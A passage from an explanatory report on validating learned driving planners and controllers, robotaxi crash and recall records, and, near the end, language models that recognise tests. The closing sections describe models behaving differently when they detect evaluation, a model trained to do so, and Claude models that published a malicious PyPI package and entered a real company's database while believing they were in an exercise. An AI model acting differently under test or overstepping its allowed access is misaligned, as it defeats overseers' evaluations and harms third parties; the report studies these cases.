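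The comparison between planners is more informative because it shows where the improvement came from. The search without learned scores needed 2 car-following takeovers in 116 miles, and adding the filter to DriveIRL reduced them from 25 in 64 miles to 1 in 88. Either written component, the search or the filter, was therefore enough to prevent most of these takeovers. Adding the inferred reward to the search also increased the distance between safety takeovers from 7.7 to 17.9 miles, and between reports of jerky driving from 2.8 to 13.4 miles.

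The filter can only remove candidates, and DriveIRL's fixed recipe for generating them sometimes left nothing good to choose from, so the car crawled or braked abruptly. The search avoided this problem by producing candidates that suited the situation.

Simulation ranked the planners roughly correctly for safety but predicted the size of the difference poorly. DriveIRL had 1.7 times as many front collisions as TreeIRL in the full-stack simulations, and 12.5 times as many takeovers per mile on the road. Part of this gap arises because collisions and takeovers are different events. At traffic lights, where the measures were nearly the same in both stages, DriveIRL did about four times worse in simulation and eight times worse on the road. The comfort ranking reversed. DriveIRL was smoother in simulation, but testers on the road reported discomfort more often with it than with TreeIRL.

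### What a safety takeover measures

Collisions are of little use for comparing planners on the road, because the safety driver intervenes before they happen. Takeovers are used instead, but they depend on the driver's judgement. When Tomov and colleagues re-simulated the takeovers without the intervention, a substantial number did not end in a collision. They defend the measure as a record of what a passenger would have felt. That is reasonable, but one planner can seem more dangerous than another without being so.

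The paper's comfort data suggest that results can depend heavily on human judgement. People in the car reported 20 cases of mildly uncomfortable braking with DriveIRL, while a classifier that used only the car's recorded motion found one. With TreeIRL, people reported 21 cases and the classifier found 17. The classifier may have missed something that people felt in DriveIRL, or testers who had just taken over several times may have become more critical. The paper states that TreeIRL did better on every road measure, but by the classifier's count, DriveIRL braked uncomfortably less often.

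In everyday driving, most takeovers are not emergencies. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 m/s. The car decelerated at more than 5 m/s² within the next three seconds in only 85 of them (1.5%). The researchers could calculate a time to collision for 3,662 of the takeovers, and it fell below two seconds in 142.

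California used to require companies to report every deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped this requirement because such reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation which keeps the system from driving reliably, and they must also report hard braking. The narrower definition excludes many uninformative reports. But a learned planner that follows too closely because the drivers in its training data did has not obviously malfunctioned or degraded, so a takeover for that reason might not appear in the reports unless it involved hard braking.

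*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* accepts forecasts of takeover rates for planning a test programme but not for supporting safety claims. A falling rate can mean that the car has improved, that it drives on easier roads or that its drivers trust it more. Takeovers are better suited to comparing planners in similar traffic over the same period, as Tomov and colleagues did. Even then, a 12.5-fold difference is convincing, but a 20% difference would not be.

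### A delay between planner and post-processing

None of the four planners guarantees a trajectory that a real car can follow, so another program has to correct the output before it reaches the steering and brakes. Tomov and colleagues tried two such programs. *Lab2Car* (2024) describes the more thorough one, which turns a planned trajectory into constraints and calculates a new trajectory that satisfies them. The other, a light smoother, makes only small corrections. On the car's hardware, DriveIRL took 73 ms on average and up to 247 ms with Lab2Car, compared with 15 ms on average and up to 26 ms with the smoother.

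DriveIRL drove better with Lab2Car, the slower program. On the road, it braked harshly once in 41 miles with Lab2Car and once every 8.7 miles with the smoother. The search-based planner did better with the smoother, braking harshly once every 9.2 miles, compared with once every 5.2 miles with Lab2Car.

Tomov and colleagues suspect that the delay caused this. The search-based planner starts each plan from the state the car should be in if it carried out the previous plan. Suppose the first plan is to brake gently and then steadily harder. The planner runs again while Lab2Car is still processing the first command, so the new plan starts as if the car were already braking and adds a little more. After several rounds, the planned braking is much harder than the car's actual braking. When Lab2Car catches up, it receives what looks like a sudden command to make an emergency stop. DriveIRL starts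 from the car's measured state, so its commands do not build up in this way.

The combination caused the problem, since each program worked well with a different partner. The light simulations could not have revealed it because they ran the planner alone. The full-stack simulations showed the effect but greatly understated it. In them, the search-based planner tapped the brakes only 7% more often with Lab2Car than with the smoother, compared with about 2.5 times as often per mile on the road. Tomov and colleagues therefore used the smoother for TreeIRL and Lab2Car for DriveIRL. This was fair to both planners, but it means that the two systems compared on the road differed in both the planner and the program paired with it.

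### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

In a J-turn, a car accelerates in reverse, spins through 180° and drives off forwards without changing its direction of travel. Researchers study the manoeuvre as a last resort when braking alone cannot prevent a collision. Timing is critical because a late change of steering can't be undone once the car is spinning.

Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT*, developed a controller for it in the CARLA driving simulator. Language-model agents proposed a schedule of commands, watched the simulated result and revised the schedule to reduce a written cost:

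cost = α₁ × heading error + α₂ × collision + α₃ × jerk

The heading error is the difference from a 180° turn, "collision" is 0 or 1, and the α values are weights. A trial succeeded if the final heading was within 10° of the target. The success rate in repeated runs from identical starting states was 90.11% for a sedan and 70.57% for a sports coupé.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) describes an *independent acceptance test* of the resulting controller, G-Maneuver, using criteria and conditions that played no part in training. The test kept the 10° tolerance so that the results would be comparable, but counted only rotation while the controller was active. It also required the car to be settled when the controller handed back control. During the last half second, the car could rotate no faster than 20°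 per second, and the angle between where it pointed and where it was moving (the *sideslip*) could not exceed 15°. The training cost had no such requirement, so a car that ended up facing the right way while still sliding could score well.

To choose the conditions, the researchers combined SOTIF's idea of a triggering condition with STPA, the hazard analysis mentioned earlier. For each physical limit, they asked how the turn could exceed it, which measurement would show this, which command would cause it and which condition would make that command more likely. Tyres, for example, can only produce a limited force. A high lateral acceleration shows that they are near the limit, too much steering takes them past it, and a wet road makes this more likely, so weather became a test condition. The full set was:

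| What varied | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | Changes the grip |
| Wait before the turn | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | Changes how settled the car is at the start |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | Shifts the timing of the spin |
| Heading change at which the spin phase ends | 75°, 90°, 105° | Shifts the timing of the spin |
| Time of day | Day, night | Should make no difference |
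| Time simulated after the turn | 0, 5, 10 s | Should make no difference |

Each of the 1,152 combinations ran once. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and passed the whole test in 195 (16.9%). It turned too little in 666 trials and too much in 271. The two conditions that should have made no difference made almost none, which is good evidence that the other effects did not come from the test equipment.

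G-Maneuver's pass rate did fall from 90% to 17%, but 17% is not an estimate of its pass rate on a new road, because the trials give every combination equal weight, however often it occurs in real use. The trials also replace two thresholds that training had chosen, so they change the controller as well as its surroundings. The car never passed with six of the twelve pairs of thresholds. It also never passed after a wait of 0.5 seconds, probably because the simulator had just placed it on the road and its suspension was still moving. With the best pair of thresholds, it passed 54 of 96 trials. All 54 were among the 72 with a longer wait, a pass rate of 75% across four kinds of weather. Fog had the lowest pass rate, 4.9%, but the cars in those trials were already rolling when the turn began, so the cause could be the fog or the rolling start.

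The thresholds also interacted. At a reverse speed of 10 m/s, ending the spin phase later improved the results, but at 6 m/s the car passed only with the earliest setting. Engineers who varied one threshold at a time could easily have concluded that ending it later always helped.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also replayed the results to see whether a search could have found the same pattern with fewer trials. The search began with the extreme values and then concentrated on the borders between passes and failures. In 631 trials, it found 181 of the 195 passes and all the main patterns, but missed two small groups of passes. By then it had tried every value of every condition, so a coverage score based on values alone would have been perfect despite the missed groups.

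### How the looser score picked the worst setting

The simulation software counted any turn within 25° of the target as a success, as long as no collision was recorded. It kept measuring the heading until the end of the run, even after the controller had finished. By this score, the best pair of thresholds was 18 m/s and 105°, with a success rate of 54.2%, but that pair never passed in the independent test.

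With these thresholds, the car had typically turned only 158° when the controller handed back control. It then kept coasting round until it faced roughly the right way, and this counted as a success. On a real road, another driver or program would have had to take over a car that was still turning.

The built-in score counted 156 successes, of which 76 failed the independent test. It also rejected 115 trials that the independent test accepted, 73 of them only because of a collision recorded while the simulator was resetting the scene. Narrowing the tolerance would therefore not have fixed the score. Fixing it required measuring the right period and checking whether the car was under control at the end.

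TreeIRL's results contain a milder example of the same problem. In the light simulations, DriveIRL stayed closest of the seven planners to the human driver's path, with an average distance of 3.53 m, compared with 3.75 m for TreeIRL. Similarity to human driving is close to what the scoring network learned to achieve. If Tomov and colleagues had chosen a planner by average distance alone, they would have picked DriveIRL, which later needed a takeover every 1.4 miles.

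### Two turns with a real car

A failed J-turn can end in a rollover, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues used the simulations to choose a setting they expected to be safe for a real car. A Mini Cooper with a steering robot then performed two J-turns in an empty car park at about 6 m/s. It turned 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the tolerance, and remained stable.

| Indicator | Real car, two runs | Accepted simulations, mean |
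|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° and 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rotation rate | 40 and 128° per second | 150° per second |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.6° and 1.9° | 0.25° |

The heading change matched well. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also count sideslip and speed-adjusted rotation rate as matching, but the evidence for these is weaker. The car had no sideslip sensor, so they calculated sideslip from the heading, assuming that the car kept moving in a straight line. This method gives a peak of about 90° for any complete reversal, so the agreement between 87.6° on the road and about 85° in simulation was almost guaranteed. Dividing each peak rotation rate by the top speed gives a rough check, with about 7 and 23 degrees per metre for the real runs and 16 for simulated runs under the development conditions. The match is loose, and the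 two real runs differ from each other more than either differs from the simulation.

The simulator's lateral acceleration and roll did not match the real car's. It gave 3.5 to 11 times the real lateral acceleration but only about a tenth of the real roll. In a real car, stronger sideways acceleration makes the body lean more, so the two errors together point to a fault in how the simulator models the suspension. Neither the simulation nor the road test alone would have exposed this. The suspected fault also affects the earlier results, because the failures with an unsettled suspension came from the same simulator.

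After two successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also drove the real car only in settings where they expected success. That was the responsible choice, but it leaves open whether the settings that failed in simulation would also fail on a real car.

### What remained untested about the inferred reward

In TreeIRL, the written cost kept the vehicle from running into the one ahead, which was the easiest requirement to write down. In G-Maneuver, the independent criteria revealed that a score rewarded the wrong thing. G-Maneuver had no inferred reward to examine, and Tomov and colleagues did not test what the inferred reward in TreeIRL depends on. The road tests are limited evidence of this, because different rewards can produce the same driving and the tests took place in the city where Motional had recorded its simulation scenarios.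 The search can also hide the scoring network's mistakes. If the network has learned to score a dangerous trajectory highly, nobody will notice as long as the search never generates that trajectory.

An experiment with a related Motional planner shows that this can happen. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) took a planner whose reward came from 80 hours of human driving. They rebuilt its last layers so that the reward depended only on named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". They then drove it on closed sites while a display showed the strength of each concept.

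At one spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place. The case of the child and the lamp needed this kind of test, which changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. The test required no statistics and very little driving, but someone had to suspect the cone first.

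The car also stopped for a cyclist in every test, so a pass/fail record would have shown no failures. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The researchers later found that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. It had chosen trajectories that would have hit the rider, and separate rule-based software had overridden it each time. The safety driver could see the low value and had already begun to approach the cyclist more slowly.

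Tomov and colleagues could look for similar faults by having the network score trajectories that the search rejected and recording how often one of them gets the best score. They could also keep the 100 candidates fixed, change something that should not matter, such as a parked car on the far side of the road, and check whether the network selects a different trajectory.

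## What deployed vehicles reveal after release

Motional's planner drove 268 miles on public roads in its published trial. Robotaxi fleets now cover millions of miles a week, in situations no test team selected. Their records are long enough to compare injuries with those human drivers cause, and they include failures that went undetected in every earlier stage.

### Crash rates over 271 million driverless miles

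The newest comparison comes from Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, adjusted to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault, and the benchmark leaves out freeways.

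| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Waymo publishes rates and differences, but shows its intervals only on a chart, without their values. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from the numbers it publishes, assuming the benchmark is exact. The table's intervals therefore cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

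The benchmark is an estimate. People don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons stricter on Waymo.

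IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an independent check. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 59% and 75%. IIHS also found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

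Insurance claims do not depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people in recent cars with modern driver assistance. Because the insurance claims and police reports agree, reporting habits are unlikely to explain the result.

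### Where the crash comparison stops

The percentage reduction in injury crashes depends on how often people crash in a city, as well as on how the car drives. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges more widely, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If the cars kept their average rate of 0.67 in a town where people had one injury crash per million miles, the reduction would be 33% instead of 82%. The cars' own rate might also be higher in a snowy town, since none of the five areas has much snow.

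Some of the city figures are based on very few crashes. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

The benchmark is also based on average driving, including by drunk and exhausted people, so a car can beat it without meeting the UN standard of a competent and careful driver.

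Many versions of the software drove Waymo's miles, and a fault introduced in one release may last only a few weeks before the next release removes it. The total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes one unchanged system and no deaths, and Waymo's table doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where some of the latest failures occurred. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company issued two recalls within days (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). NHTSA's *Part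 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, from May 2026, covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Vehicles can have all of these faults and still have a low crash rate if the faults rarely lead to a crash.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at roughly 7 mph.

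Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report the following month that the collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, which is normally cautious but here caused much of the danger. The triggering condition was a person lying low on the ground in the car's path after an impact. The functional insufficiency was partly in perception, because the software failed to locate her, and partly in the specification, because it allowed the car to move after a collision without confirming that the space around it was clear.

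Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the fleet had only a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the scenario in that distance, so years of uneventful driving would have been weak evidence that it could not happen. If engineers had thought of the scenario, they could have staged it much earlier with a dummy under a stopped car.

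The crash was obvious without special monitoring, but the authorities did not immediately get a full account of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission under a 2024 consent order. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information.

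The recall covered 950 cars, and the new software kept a car stationary after a collision of this kind. We don't know whether it would have worked in service, because Cruise never resumed driverless passenger trips and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise could have tested the repair directly by staging the scenario many times. By the rule of three, confirming it from ordinary traffic alone would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence.

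### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals stop. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but drove on too early. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had long included features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

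The triggering condition was therefore a stopped bus that the software interpreted as waiting for the Waymo to move. The functional insufficiency was that the software prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the stop arm. This could happen without a fault in either the older features or the new prediction method. A retest of prediction accuracy alone could have missed the hazard, because it arose from how another part of the software used the predictions.

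Waymo says its field monitoring identified the first known event, on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report of this incident. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

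FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, discovered the problem only after the Georgia case, when staff reviewed video from cameras on the buses. The bus drivers had not reported any violations. Staff found 20, going back to the first week of classes in August. Some may therefore predate the broad rollout of the new release in mid-September, in which case the release was not the only cause.

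### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for the school bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

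The first complaints after the correction are hard to interpret because some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a memo of 20 November in which the Austin district counted five more violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director says two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

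One of these later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal accident investigators' preliminary report, the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A change to the software's priorities would not prevent this, because the system left the decision to a person who could get it wrong. The car park test would not have revealed this problem either unless it included the remote assistants.

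Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. A policy trained to imitate traffic on that street would have learned to pass too, and its behaviour would have matched the recordings. Passing was recognisable as a mistake only because Texas law specifies what drivers must do.

In November 2026, NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

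The two statements can both be true. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the correction was much longer and the fleet was driving more. The rate per encounter with a stopped bus could therefore have fallen even though most incidents came after November 2025. Those incidents still show that the first correction did not eliminate the hazard, and the absence of citations since March suggests that later changes may have helped. Measuring how much they helped would require the number of stopped buses the cars met, which neither side has published.

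Without that number, nobody can check the comparison with human drivers either. The Austin district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all traffic, compared with a few dozen by Waymo, but Waymo has far fewer cars. The district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A single software release can spread a fault to thousands of cars, or repair one just as fast if the engineers have found every cause.

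### How field data return to development

ISO 21448's clause on the operation phase requires manufacturers to define a field-monitoring process before release. When monitoring reveals an unknown triggering condition or a wrong assumption, they assess the risk, restrict or change the function if necessary, and repeat the affected parts of the analysis. Once a scenario is known, engineers can rebuild it in simulation. Field data can also replace guesses in the SOTIF calculation, such as the guess at how often another vehicle is close behind when the car brakes needlessly.

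What developers learn from deployed vehicles depends on what someone records. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a California school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day, and a formal crash report followed within a week. The school-bus passes involved no collision, so a system built around crash reports was unlikely to reveal them. According to IIHS, US companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for other fleets.

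The new UN rules go further, requiring manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how their systems perform and vehicles to store safety-relevant data for inspection, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". A definition of these occurrences centred on collisions would leave out cases like the first school-bus passes.

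The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles already separates two tasks. *In-service monitoring* means collecting evidence of safety in the field, from the manufacturer and other sources, and *in-service reporting* is what the manufacturer passes on. Other sources were important in Austin, where the cameras were on the buses. The same regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level higher than that of comparable manually driven vehicles. A fleet's overall risk could be well below that level even if it behaved worse than human drivers around school buses, so an authority that looked only at overall risk might see no reason to act.

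### Running new software without control

In *shadow mode*, a new version of the software receives live data from a car's sensors and calculates what it would do, while a person or the current version drives. Engineers log the moments when its choice differs from the driver's. This tests the new version in real traffic without putting anyone at risk from its decisions.

If a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses in a week and a new version would move off too early at one in 200 of them, the log will record about 25 disagreements before the new version controls any car. The current version keeps each car waiting in the meantime. A fault like the one from August 2025 could well have shown up this way, but the Cruise fault would have done so only by extraordinary luck, because the new version would have had to be running during a collision that left someone under the car.

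Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so the new version never reaches the states that its own errors would create. When the two versions disagree, engineers need a closed-loop simulation to find out what would have happened if the new version had been driving. Most disagreements will be harmless differences in driving style, and someone has to separate them from the ones that matter.

The choice of reference matters even more when the objective is inferred from human driving. If engineers compare the new version with human drivers from the same population that supplied its training data, both may pass a school bus with its stop arm out, or follow too closely, and the log would show no disagreement. Engineers would catch both passing the bus if they checked against a written rule about stop arms.

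### The road as a laboratory

Eriksson objects that European approval rules make the public subjects in an experiment. The argument starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why an algorithm can be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, outsiders lack the skills to read it, or it is too complex for even experts to understand. Eriksson adds a fourth reason, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment, so laboratory inspection cannot fully reveal it. European regulators limit where the car may drive, but both the technology and the regulation keep changing after release, in what Eriksson calls "a continuously extended laboratory".

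Cruise estimated that a crash like its own would rarely recur, which supports the reply that no feasible testing before release would find every danger. Waiting until the uncertainty was gone would mean never releasing any car, and if the crash comparisons hold, people would suffer injuries that the cars could have prevented.

That reply justifies learning from deployment, but not every way of doing so. Laboratory experiments normally have stopping conditions that someone other than the experimenter can enforce. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. NHTSA asked the company whether it had paused or planned to, and a year passed between the agency's first investigation and its inquiry into the correction. The children at the bus stops bore the risk in the meantime, although they had not agreed to it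 and many would never ride in a robotaxi.

A pause can also cause harm, since people might have made the same trips in cars that crash more often. But the district had asked for a limit on certain hours, which would have left most of the service running. California's freeway ban shows that an authority can impose such a limit while engineers look for the cause. Under the UN and European rules, approval authorities will have to decide in advance which field results would trigger a limit. Otherwise, the company whose cars are being observed will decide.

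## Systems that behave differently when they recognise a test

Staged testing assumes that a system will behave the same way in use as in a test if the conditions are the same. Better brake models and more lifelike images can bring test conditions closer to those in use, but they don't help if the system recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

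Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected when they were being tested for emissions and turned the full emission controls on only during the test.

The software recognised the test from simple cues. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's notice of violation, which lists them as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The official test follows a fixed sequence of speeds on laboratory rollers, where nobody needs to steer, and hardly any real journey matches that pattern.

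Repeating the laboratory test would only have confirmed the pass, and the agency's routine checks of cars already in use had not revealed a problem. The difference was found because a non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, commissioned West Virginia University to test a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 on the road as well as in the laboratory. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by California's air regulator, CARB, this work prompted the official investigations, and Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained the software after the authorities demanded an explanation.

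The European Union later added a road test to its approval process. Since September 2017, new models have had to meet a nitrogen-oxide limit while portable instruments measure their exhaust in ordinary traffic. Software can't recognise this test by a fixed sequence of speeds, but it could still react to another pattern, such as the prescribed shares of town, country and motorway driving.

People designed Volkswagen's deception, but the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the difference in behaviour. Suppose a system never fails when it picks up a cue that it is in a test, and otherwise fails with probability q. If it picks up the cue in a share d of tests, its failure rate in tests is

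(1 − d) × q

With d = 99% and q = 10%, the tests show a failure rate of 0.1%. A run of 3,000 passes would support the same upper limit, so a system with an excellent test record could still fail one time in ten in use. If the system also mistakes a share f of real use for a test, its failure rate in use is (1 − f) × q, and the tests understate that rate by a factor of (1 − f) ÷ (1 − d). When f equals d, the factor is 1. Tests are therefore less misleading for a system that suspects a test everywhere than for one that can tell tests from real use.

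### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing models transcripts of tests and of real conversations or coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

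Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. In the first systematic measurement, from 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 on tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differ.

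Li and colleagues also found that the choice of materials can distort such scores. Every model they tested rated real sessions with Anthropic's Claude models as more natural than real sessions with other companies' models. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, when ideally it would explain none. A set of questions that worked well for one model could also be close to useless for another, so a low score may mean only that the researchers asked the wrong questions.

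These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. They don't show whether it considers during a task that it might be being tested. The simplest evidence of that is its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5, although both could distinguish tests from real use when asked.

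Researchers can also look inside the network for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, with weights fitted to separate two kinds of input. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. However, test prompts also differ from real ones in ordinary ways, such as tidier wording, and a probe may detect those differences even if the model doesn't connect them with being tested.

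Anthropic now publishes a measure of how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. An investigator examines each test transcript using interpretability tools, which read the model's internals, and a judge scores the effect from 1 to 10. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

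### Recognising a test and acting on it

A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice, but it doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse as a result. cheema objects that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to discount the other safety results. If the model only added a remark about the odd scenario, readers could ignore the 43%. If it refused to do something harmful that it would have done for a real customer, the tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

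Two results summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) support separating whether a system recognises a test from whether it behaves differently as a result. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. Knecht and colleagues found that written mentions of being in a test have little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. That finding is less reassuring about recognition that the models don't write down.

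An experiment can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the recognition while keeping the task the same. Hua and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, much as Volkswagen's engineers had programmed their cars. They then adjusted the internal activations associated with that recognition, and the model behaved during a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that the method can reveal a difference deliberately trained into a model, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Li and colleagues do, however, cite other studies, including work on Sonnet 4.5, in which similar adjustments changed safety-relevant behaviour.

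### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which they had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected.

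In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise materials that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package. No package with that name existed yet on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Mythos 5 registered an account there and published malicious code under the name. Fifteen outside computers installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

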